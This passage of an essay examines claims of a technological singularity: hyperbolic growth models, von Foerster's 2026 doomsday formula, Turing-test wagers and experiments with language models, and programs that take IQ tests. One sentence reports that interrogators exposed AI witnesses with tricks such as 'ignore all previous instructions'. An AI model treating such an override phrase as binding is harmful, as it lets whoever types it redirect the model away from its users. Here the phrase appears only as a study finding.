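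The exponent can be any number above 1, not only 2. For dx/dt = kx^(1+e), with e above zero and x starting at 1, the same method shows that x becomes infinite at year 1/(ek). With k at 0.1, x becomes infinite at year 10 when e is 1, year 20 when e is 0.5 and year 100 when e is 0.1. When e is zero, growth is exponential and x never becomes infinite. If an economist measured e as 0.05, plus or minus 0.05, x could become infinite at year 100, at any later date, or never.

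Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite on any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay, gives the example dx/dt = x log x, in which the logarithm of x grows exponentially. One can check whether a quantity ever becomes infinite by adding up the time it takes for each small increase. The total is finite for dx/dt = kx² but infinite for dx/dt = x log x, although x soon becomes extremely large in the second case. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth is therefore not by itself evidence of a singularity in the strict sense.

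### The speed explosion

In a 1996 passage that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky described how AI might produce hyperbolic growth. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made the argument in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that AI systems as good as human designers take over the job, running on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which adds up to 4 because each term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the designers complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

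This is the square law again. At every doubling, the designers' speed lies exactly on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t).

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Both would happen together if each generation of machines were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast. Speed and intelligence would then pass every finite level within the four years.

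The sum is correct, but the later steps are hard to believe. After twenty doublings, the designers think about a million times as fast as at the start, and the next doubling takes them one minute. In that minute, somebody also has to manufacture and install the new chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth of this kind can't become infinite unless the time for a complete cycle of improvement shrinks towards zero. If manufacturing adds a month to every cycle, however fast the designers think, the cycles shrink only towards one month. Growth then becomes exponential, though computers would still get about 4,000 times faster every year.

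Hutter asked who would notice a speed explosion. If a computer simulated a whole society and its surroundings faster and faster, the inhabitants would notice no change, because everything around them would speed up too. People outside would see activity they could no longer follow or perhaps even distinguish from noise. They might be able to measure the computer's speed, but they could not infer that the simulated minds had become more intelligent, since faster minds and more intelligent minds would look much the same from outside.

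Bostrom expressed the feedback as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to what he calls optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system supplies its own effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. One of Bostrom's curves becomes infinite after 18 months, but that figure follows from the numbers he put in, so the curve illustrates a possibility and does not forecast a date. A forecast would require measuring recalcitrance in systems that nobody has built yet.

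Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, did use measured numbers. In this model, human engineers improve AI at a steady percentage rate until it matches them. AI then takes over the engineering, and growth switches from exponential to the square law. Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance. He assumed that this doubles every 18 months and that a human brain had 100 times the capacity of the best computer. Under these assumptions, AI takes ten years to match humans, and its performance becomes infinite a little over two years later, in about 2032.

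Kendiukhov offers the calculation only as an illustration, and notes that a tenfold error in the brain's capacity would move the date by less than five years. But the published estimates he cites for the brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. By the lowest estimate, the best computer had already overtaken the brain when he wrote, while the highest changes the result of the calculation from 12 years to about 42.

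### Many advocates claim only exponential growth

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) contrasted 1/(1 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 1 because it becomes infinite there, with 2^t, which is finite at every t. He pointed out that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for growth of the second kind. Kurzweil's date of 2045, for example, depends on the hardware threshold he chose, and no formula becomes infinite in that year.

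Walsh also showed that a machine could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose that each gain is half the size of the last. A machine that starts at 1 and first gains ½ will then gain ¼, then ⅛, and so on, but it will never become more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. With Yudkowsky's designers, the waiting times halve instead while the speed keeps doubling, so the speed becomes infinite in four years. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers both cases, and telling them apart would require measuring the gains and the waiting times.

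### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to real data is the population formula that Thorstad used as a warning. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in November 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They arrived at that date by assuming that the population would keep growing as it had for two thousand years.

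Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger population would have better technology and would therefore grow faster. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted this formula to them:

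Population = 179 billion ÷ T^0.99, where T is the number of years left until 2026.87.

In the notation used above, e is 1.01, so the growth almost exactly follows the square law. The estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

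The date has now passed. According to FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a World Bank series, about 8.2 billion people were alive in mid-2025, 0.9% more than a year earlier. The formula compares with the real population as follows:

| Start of year | Population from the formula | Real population | Yearly growth from the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
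| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

For decades the real population was ahead of the formula's prediction. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around then.

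The formula's failure showed in the growth rate before it showed in the total. By 1987 the population was growing much more slowly than the formula required, though the total was still above the prediction. Kendiukhov puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. For more than twenty years after that, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the population was still on track for the predicted doomsday date.

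The formula fails even if we move doomsday to the spring of 2032, the latest date within its margin of error. With the other numbers unchanged, it still gives about 25 billion people for the start of 2025, three times the real figure. A claim of hyperbolic growth can thus fail long before its date arrives, which makes it much easier to check than a simple prediction that something will happen by a certain year.

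The date may also be less certain than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, notes that a doomsday in about 2100 also fits the old estimates reasonably well if the exponent is slightly different.

Von Foerster probably did not believe in his predicted date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and calls it tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks its larger point was that people can't predict an adaptive system from its past. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and always defended the paper in print as if he meant it.

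Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster had urged them to do so, and wanted the average family to have just over two children, but his formula had no term for that choice. People chose to have fewer children anyway, and the United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. The model of feedback between population and technology had fitted two thousand years of data, but it did not predict that families would get smaller.

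### Curves through the whole of history

Other writers have fitted similar curves to history as a whole. Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the computer and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov did much the same with his own list. In 2018 the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to each list, in which the number of milestones per year is inversely proportional to the time left before a critical date. The critical date was 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's.

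Korotayev reads the dates as turning points after which development will begin to slow down, so he does not expect infinitely many breakthroughs in 2029. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of the milestones that Kurzweil used, had earlier fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He preferred the logistic curve and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. Kurzweil had forecast runaway growth from much the same milestones as Korotayev and Modis used.

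Unlike a population, milestones can't be counted in an agreed way. Hutter warns readers to be wary of how Kurzweil selected his data, and credits the point to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. People know far more, and care more, about the past century than about the last ice age, so a list of great events will tend to get denser towards the time it was written, whether or not change was speeding up.

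Kendiukhov quotes a more general form of Korotayev's reading from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population did go through such a change, but it came more than fifty years before the calculated date. If the same is true of the milestones, 2027 and 2029 are poor guides to when the change will come. And if any departure from the curve counts as a change of regime, the prediction can't fail, because every hyperbola has to stop fitting the data before it reaches infinity.

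### What replaces infinity

Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics forbids infinite computing, but reply that the limits are extremely far away. Hutter argues that if machines turned the whole planet into the most efficient computers physics allows, the result would be finite but different enough to count as a reasonable approximation to a singularity.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that physical limits make an explosion impossible. But it loses the exactness of the mathematical definition, because someone must choose how large a finite number has to be to count. Kendiukhov avoided that choice by defining a "strong" singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, which would pass every level people might propose. He also accepts that no machine can reach infinite intelligence, so although his definition is clear, nobody will ever observe the event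 it describes.

As long as growth is hyperbolic, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date. In the example that becomes infinite at year 10, x passes a thousand about four days before the end and a million about five minutes before it, so people who chose these two thresholds would disagree by less than a week. Once growth stops being hyperbolic, the choice matters again. If manufacturing limits the chip designers to one doubling a month, they need ten months to get from a thousand to a million. Kurzweil's slower curve takes more than a decade to get from parity with all human brains to his billionfold threshold.

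A further problem is that intelligence, unlike population, has no agreed scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hutter gives a more extreme example, in which a chess program improves steadily, without any explosion, from 0 towards 1, the score for perfect play. If its skill is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the old score, the same program becomes infinitely good at the moment it plays perfectly. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.9 is only slightly worse than one that scores 0.901. For intelligence in general, nobody has shown which scale is right, so an infinite value might reflect only the choice of scale.

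One solution is to use human intelligence as the threshold, since people can already compare a machine with it. Kendiukhov defines a "weak" singularity this way, as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He doesn't require any particular growth law, and notes that the growth leading up to it could be linear or even slower. Applying this definition requires a test that both a person and a machine can take.

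## A machine that passes for human in conversation

The best-known test that people and machines can both take is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to decide which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell.

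Some people have treated passing the Turing test as the event that would set off the singularity. The AI researcher Korb (2014) wrote in *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* that passing a genuine Turing test would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity", by which he meant the point when intelligence takes off exponentially in robots. News outlets were reporting at the time that a chatbot had passed, but Korb did not think it had, and he did not expect a genuine pass soon. He called every predicted date before 2029 "just silly" and thought 500 years a reasonable estimate for modelling a human brain in software.

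Passing Turing's test is a much more definite event than a transformation of human life. But people can only agree on whether a machine has passed if they agree on the rules, and Turing left most of them open.

### The wager on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice, according to *How hard should the Turing Test be?*, a post by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet. Kapor thought human knowledge and culture were too broad for anyone to foresee when, or whether, a machine could fool a judge.

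*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) contains the wager's written rules, which fill in much of what Turing left out. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses three judges and three human "foils" who compete with the computer. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three foils for two hours each, a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

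To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The rules define a human as an unenhanced person of the year 2001, so the standard won't rise if people merge with their machines. Read strictly, the definition also excludes anyone who has become more intelligent by using an external computer, so the committee may have trouble finding qualified judges by 2029.

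The rules also don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass. A session must include at least three, each with its own interviews and votes. Suppose a computer has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, independently of the others. It will fool at least two judges out of three in about 22% of trials. In a session of three trials, it will get through this part of the test 52% of the time if it needs to pass only one trial, and 12% of the time if it needs to pass two.

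The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus about it, and their combined estimate of Kurzweil's chance of winning has stood at 85%.

### Three steps from a pass to a singularity

Korb's claim needs a three-step argument: a machine that passes the test has human-level general intelligence, a machine with general intelligence can design better machines, and once machines can do that, a runaway process begins.

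In a passage that AI Impacts quotes from his 2005 book, Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". But he distinguishes passing the test from the Singularity. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he described a pass in 2029 as one of the important changes on the way to the Singularity.

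Warwick and Shah organised the contest behind the 2014 headlines and believed that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), they argued that if a pass meant human-level intelligence, and human-level intelligence meant the end of humanity, then humanity should already have ended. They did not dispute the second claim, but rejected the first and concluded that the test has nothing to do with human-level intelligence.

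### Simple programs that people took for human

The first step looks weakest when a very simple program does well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote such a program, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version plays a psychotherapist.

ELIZA searches each message for keywords on a ranked list. The rules for the highest-ranked keyword split the sentence into parts, swap "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and fit some of the parts into a ready-made reply. In a conversation Weizenbaum published in 1966, a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there. ELIZA only had to swap the pronouns to reply, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When she added that he said she was depressed, a rule for "I am" followed by a word such as "sad" or "depressed" produced "I am sorry to hear you are depressed."

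If a message contains no keyword, ELIZA replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or brings up something it stored earlier. The woman's last message was just "Bullies". ELIZA found no keyword in it and used a stored remark, asking whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there. The question seems perceptive to someone who doesn't know the rule. The role of therapist also helps ELIZA pass for human, because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question.

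Korb says ELIZA was arguably the first program to pass, because Weizenbaum's secretary thought she was exchanging messages with him. But according to Weizenbaum's 1976 book, the secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, and she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Her reaction is good evidence that people will confide in a simple program, but it isn't evidence that she took it for a person.

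Eugene Goostman, the 2014 chatbot, had a better claim. Its programmers gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges could excuse its odd English and its ignorance. The contest took place at the Royal Society in London. It had 30 judges and five-minute conversations, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014). Judges chatted with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time and could mark each one as human, machine or unsure. Goostman fooled 33% of the judges, above the pass mark of 30%.

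That pass mark comes from a sentence in Turing's 1950 paper. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Warwick and Shah concede that this looks like a prediction, but they treat it as the rule because Turing gave no other figures. Korb reads it as only a cautious forecast, so he takes Goostman's score to mean just that the forecast came true fourteen years late.

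The transcripts make it hard to believe that Goostman had the intelligence of a 13-year-old. When a judge asked how heavy it was, the program replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things, and asked where the judge was from. The judge, a robotics expert, marked it as human. When another judge remarked that he lived in a prison of abstractions, Goostman replied, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" ELIZA could have produced much the same answer by the same method.

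At the same event a technical fault left another program, Cleverbot, silent, and its judge marked it "unsure". The contest's rules counted this as a failure to identify the machine. Warwick and Shah point out that a computer could therefore pass while switched off. A pass under those rules thus does not establish intelligence, but organisers can easily close this loophole by making judges choose which of two conversation partners is the person.

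### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection in 1981, which better rules would not remove. A judge can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined programmers writing out every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine stores them all. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues like this until the hour is up.

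The judge could ask about grief or chess, or refer back to a joke from twenty minutes earlier, and the reply would always fit. Block nevertheless thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because it never works anything out. All the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers who thought of the replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

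The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a judge has only a million sensible things to type at each turn. A chat in which the judge sends four messages would require about 10²⁴ stored replies. Eleven messages would require about 10⁶⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A two-hour interview could easily include eighty messages, and the observable universe has far too few atoms to store the replies.

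Block could accept all this, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use the phrase "the Turing test" for behaviour that is supposed to be logically sufficient for having a mind. Even a machine that is impossible to build can refute the claim that some behaviour is sufficient in this way. Someone who predicts a singularity only needs a pass to be good evidence about machines that people can actually build, and Block's machine does little to undermine this weaker claim. Longer tests make the evidence stronger, because every extra message multiplies the size of the table Block's machine would need.

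### What happened in a controlled test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; results first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with modern systems. Their 284 participants were psychology undergraduates and paid online study participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

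The researchers tested large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, and used ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. They told some models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later study with 205 new participants, every game lasted fifteen minutes. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen about 50% of the time.

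| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human far more often than they chose the real person. These models did not pass by looking up replies in a table. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of about 405 billion numbers, far fewer than the 10²⁴ replies that a table would need for even a short chat.

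At the bottom of the table, ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite. In an earlier, easier version of the test, where each interrogator talked to only one witness, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. GPT-4.5's score doubled when its instructions included a description of a character, with a few lines about slang, even though this did not double its intelligence.

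Whether a machine passes also depends on the threshold. Under the 30% threshold used in 2014, GPT-4.5 would have passed without a persona, and ELIZA would have come close, since it fooled 27% of the online participants in the five-minute games.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because a machine can win half its games only by seeming more human than half of its human rivals. That is a fair point about imitation, but interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most gave the machines little chance to fail at anything intellectually difficult. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

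A later study in Finland points the same way. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because much less Finnish than English is available for training and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They also let the model write its own instructions. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. There were too few games to rule out that Finnish judges would be right nearly two times in three. Judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person.

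The 2025 results therefore met the criterion in what Jones and Bergen regard as its standard form, with three parties, five minutes and an ordinary judge, but no agreed singularity followed. Korb could say that these were not genuine tests, or that the launch has happened and the take-off needs time. He set no deadline, so he could still give the second answer in 2050. Warwick and Shah's joke about everybody still being there has the same weakness, because they were writing only a year after Goostman passed.

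### Whether a machine that passes could design a better one

Even if passing a Turing test showed that a machine was as intelligent as an ordinary person, it wouldn't show that the machine could design computer chips or train language models, because ordinary people can't. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to outdo the cleverest people, but a Turing test compares a machine only with whichever person the judge also talks to.

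The test even penalises engineering skill. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who picked a witness as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were unusually likely to be right. A machine that solved a hard problem in chip design would reveal that it was a machine, unless the human witness was a chip designer. A machine could also be very good at designing its successors and still fail quickly because its writing is stiff and impersonal.

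An advocate can answer that people become engineers by learning. A machine with ordinary human intelligence could learn too, and its owners could then run thousands of copies at high speed. This argument is serious, but it depends on an ability to master a trade over months or years, which nobody can observe in a conversation of five minutes or two hours. Organisers could get closer to testing engineering ability by using AI engineers both as judges and as the humans the machine is compared with. A pass would then show that the machine can discuss the design of AI systems as well as engineers do, but giving it design work would be a simpler way to find out whether it can also design them.

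The last step, from designing better machines to a runaway process, doesn't follow either, since the gains could keep shrinking, as in Walsh's example. Korb himself complained that progress in making software had been painfully slow. People who now forecast an intelligence explosion rely on measurements of AI research rather than on conversation, and those measurements need separate treatment. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports that recent progress in automating AI research has led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to expect an intelligence explosion to start in 2027.

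### Longer tests, expert judges and fixed rules

Many people think that machines have passed only a weak version of the test. In 2014 Kurzweil complained about naive judges and the test's five-minute limit, and the Daily Dot quoted him as saying that an era of "premature announcements" had begun. He added that, with the right rules, the test was still the best way to assess human-level intelligence in a machine. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, said that Turing would have required much longer conversations. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objected to the newer results on the grounds that a machine can fool many people without being able to fool a trained judge.

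A longer conversation lets a judge try more subjects, and the evidence can build up without any particular minute being decisive. Warwick and Shah mock the demand for more time, saying that if five minutes is too short to doom humanity and ten is enough, there must be a fatal length in between. Their argument shows only that the boundary between too short and long enough is vague.

Training might well help judges. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Specialists can also find gaps that other people miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear were unconvincing.

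Expertise helps less than one might expect, though. In Jones and Bergen's studies, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. After a 2008 contest, an Oxford philosophy professor and his students wrote that they had found it easy to tell the machines from the people, but Warwick and Shah report that the group had been right in five of nine tests.

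A harder test would detect machines better but would not necessarily measure intelligence better. A judge might expose a machine by typing gibberish, but the difference this reveals between the machine and a person may have nothing to do with how well either of them thinks. A machine that passed a two-hour test by determined experts would have shown considerable breadth, though one that failed might still be more capable than any of those experts.

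People who ask for a harder test every time a machine passes can be accused of changing the standard after the fact. Kurzweil has a good defence against this charge because he published his rules twelve years before Goostman's pass, and he rejected that pass even though he had bet that a machine would succeed. Someone who first asks for expert judges after a machine has fooled ordinary ones doesn't have that defence, even if expert judges are a good idea.

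The wager's rules let the committee choose the judges by its "best judgment" and don't require experts, so it could pick three people as naive as those Kurzweil complained about. The rules can be changed if they turn out to be unfair or contrary to Turing's intent, but both men have to agree on any change as long as both are available.

Fixing the rules in advance can therefore settle who wins the bet, but not whether a pass would start the singularity. If a computer meets both parts of the pass mark in 2029, Korb could say that the singularity has been launched, while by Kurzweil's dates it would still be about sixteen years away.

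## A machine that scores as well as a person on an IQ test

An IQ test could be a starting point for turning "as intelligent as a human" into a threshold, as Kendiukhov's weak singularity requires. A person and a machine can take the same test, and its questions have fixed answers, so anyone with the key can mark it without judging who seems human. The mark is then converted to a score on a scale where the average person gets 100.

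### Defining AI by a test score

Few people have defined the singularity by IQ, but several have defined artificial intelligence by test scores. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, argued that psychologists had already made intelligence measurable. They started from the rule that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at every established and validated intelligence test. (Psychologists validate a test by showing statistically that it measures what they want it to measure.) They then widened the rule into a research programme, psychometric AI, which aims to build a system that does at least solidly on all validated tests of mental ability, including mechanical skill and creativity. In one creativity test, people list as many unusual uses for tin cans as they can.

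Requiring a machine to pass every test is much stricter than requiring it to pass one. Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, could solve in seconds a block puzzle that can take a clever person half an hour, and they regarded that as only a beginning. They answered the objection that nobody can list all possible tests by saying that a test only has to meet the profession's ordinary statistical standards. But psychologists keep validating new tests, so a machine that qualifies one year could fall short the next. Bringsjord and Schimanski also didn't say what score counts as solid.

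IBM's Watson computer had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* when the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, published *A challenge to Watson* (2011). He offered to have experts build a unique set of tests that would give any computer an IQ score. At the easier of the challenge's two levels, programmers could give the computer data and then write procedures to organise it. At the stricter level, they had to supply all the procedures before any data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the stricter level.

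Dobrev (2018), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, defined AI as any program whose IQ is above a chosen value. The program plays about a thousand games of up to a thousand moves each in an artificial world whose rules it has to discover, and its IQ is its average success over many such worlds, between 0 and 1. This measure is unrelated to human IQ tests. Dobrev wanted to exclude prior knowledge, and objected that both Turing's and Detterman's tests require an educated intellect, so a brilliant machine with no English would fail them.

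Dobrev set the threshold at 0.7. He admitted this was arbitrary and said he would change it if it turned out to be far from the human level. To find out, somebody would have to give people his test. His scale is clear, but the human level on it would be hard to establish. Dobrev himself thinks that untrained people would do badly, and that their results would depend on their education, how much time they had and how seriously they took the test.

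### A student's program takes twelve tests

Detterman doubted that anyone would take up his challenge soon, but a program had already done something close to it. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003), Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written in Perl, that scored near the human average on several tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). Much of the code only read the questions and formatted the answers.

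The program exploits the fact that most IQ questions belong to a few types. It looks for keywords that identify the type and then applies the rules for it. Suppose somebody types in "What is the next number in the sequence 7 10 13 16?" The program works through it like this:

1. It finds "what" together with "number" and "sequence", which mark a series question.
2. It checks that the series contains only digits and spaces, so it has to continue numbers and not letters.
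3. It compares the series with the patterns that test writers use most, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, squares, cubes and the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it.
4. It finds a constant difference of 3, adds 3 to 16 and answers 19.

The same method solves some series that look harder. In 0 1 3 6 11 19, the differences are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. These are Fibonacci numbers, so the next difference is 13 and the answer is 32.

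For word questions, the program has a list of 25,143 words. One question is to find two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara". The program searches for endings that turn "ma" into a word on its list, and tries each on the other two. With "ke" it gets "make" and "fake", but "charake" is not on the list. With "de" it gets "made", "fade" and "charade", so it answers "de" without having any representation of what a charade is.

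Series and word completion were almost all that it could do. Sanghi and Dowe had ideas for handling number grids, directions, comparisons, codes and odd-one-out questions, but had not yet programmed them. These are the scores they reported, from highest to lowest:

| Test | Program | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenck, no. 7 | 112.5 | 90 to 110 |
| Eysenck, no. 8 | 110 | 90 to 110 |
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
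| Eysenck, nos. 1, 2 and 5 | 107.5 on each | 90 to 110 |
| Eysenck, no. 4 | 103.25 | 90 to 110 |
| Eysenck, no. 3 | 101 | 90 to 110 |
| Eysenck, no. 6 | 95 | 90 to 110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80 to 120 |
| All twelve tests | 96.27 | 92 to 108 |

Somebody helped the program by reformatting most of the questions by hand before entering them. For example, tests print "wi..nt" when they want two letters that end one word and begin another, such as "de" for "wide" and "dent", but the program needed "2-wi-nt". When the program couldn't take a question at all, as with pictures, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing, so a picture question with five options earned it a fifth of a mark.

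The average also depends on how the tests are weighted. Eight of the twelve come from one psychologist, Hans Eysenck, who wrote *Know Your Own I.Q.*, so a program that suits his style of question gets credit for it eight times. The program's average on his tests is 105.5. If each source counts once, the overall average is (108 + 105.5 + 59 + 84 + 60) ÷ 5, or about 83. On the usual scale, roughly 87% of people score higher than that.

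Sanghi and Dowe wrote that a program should ideally not be specific to one test, since it would be odd for it to score over 120 on one and under 50 on another. Their own program came fairly close to this, scoring 112.5 on one test and 59 on another. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that needed language and general knowledge.

### If an average score is enough, the event happened in 2003

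The singularity cannot be defined as the moment when a machine matches the average person on an IQ test. The Perl program scored above 100 on eight tests, so by this definition the singularity happened in 2003. Hardly anyone would accept that, since people carried on as before.

This objection is like the one from ELIZA's success in conversation, but it is harder to dismiss by blaming gullible judges, because nobody had to be fooled. Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are open to it because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner only reads out a list of questions with known answers, which makes the test easy to mark but also easy to write a program for. A judge in a Turing test, by contrast, can ask what the machine meant by its last reply.

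A defender of IQ as a threshold can reply that the Perl program never really passed, and could require the machine to take the test in the same form as people do. This would disqualify the 2003 program only temporarily, since changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt" is a small job that Sanghi and Dowe expected better code to take over. The requirement matters more for pictures, because someone who describes a puzzle as a row of squares, each with a diagonal line, has already decided which features are important.

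The defender could also insist on tests that the programmers have not seen. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the Perl program did pass tests that were new to it. Its programmer knew the types of question, though, and the program would have failed a test made up of unfamiliar types. Sanghi and Dowe concede this and add that a person would very probably still understand most of the questions on such a test.

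A third repair is to require a variety of tasks. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists usually give in person, covers vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic, memory, picture puzzles and building patterns from blocks. Bringsjord and Schimanski mention questions such as why manufacturers make car tyres of rubber and not plastic, which a list of series types would not help a machine answer.

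Varied questions matter more when testing machines than when testing people. A person who is good at continuing number series also tends to have a large vocabulary, follow complicated arguments and learn new work quickly. A few dozen questions therefore give some evidence about thousands of abilities that the test leaves out. Nobody has shown that the same links hold in machines, and they plainly didn't hold in the Perl program, which could continue a series as well as many adults but couldn't have followed a recipe.

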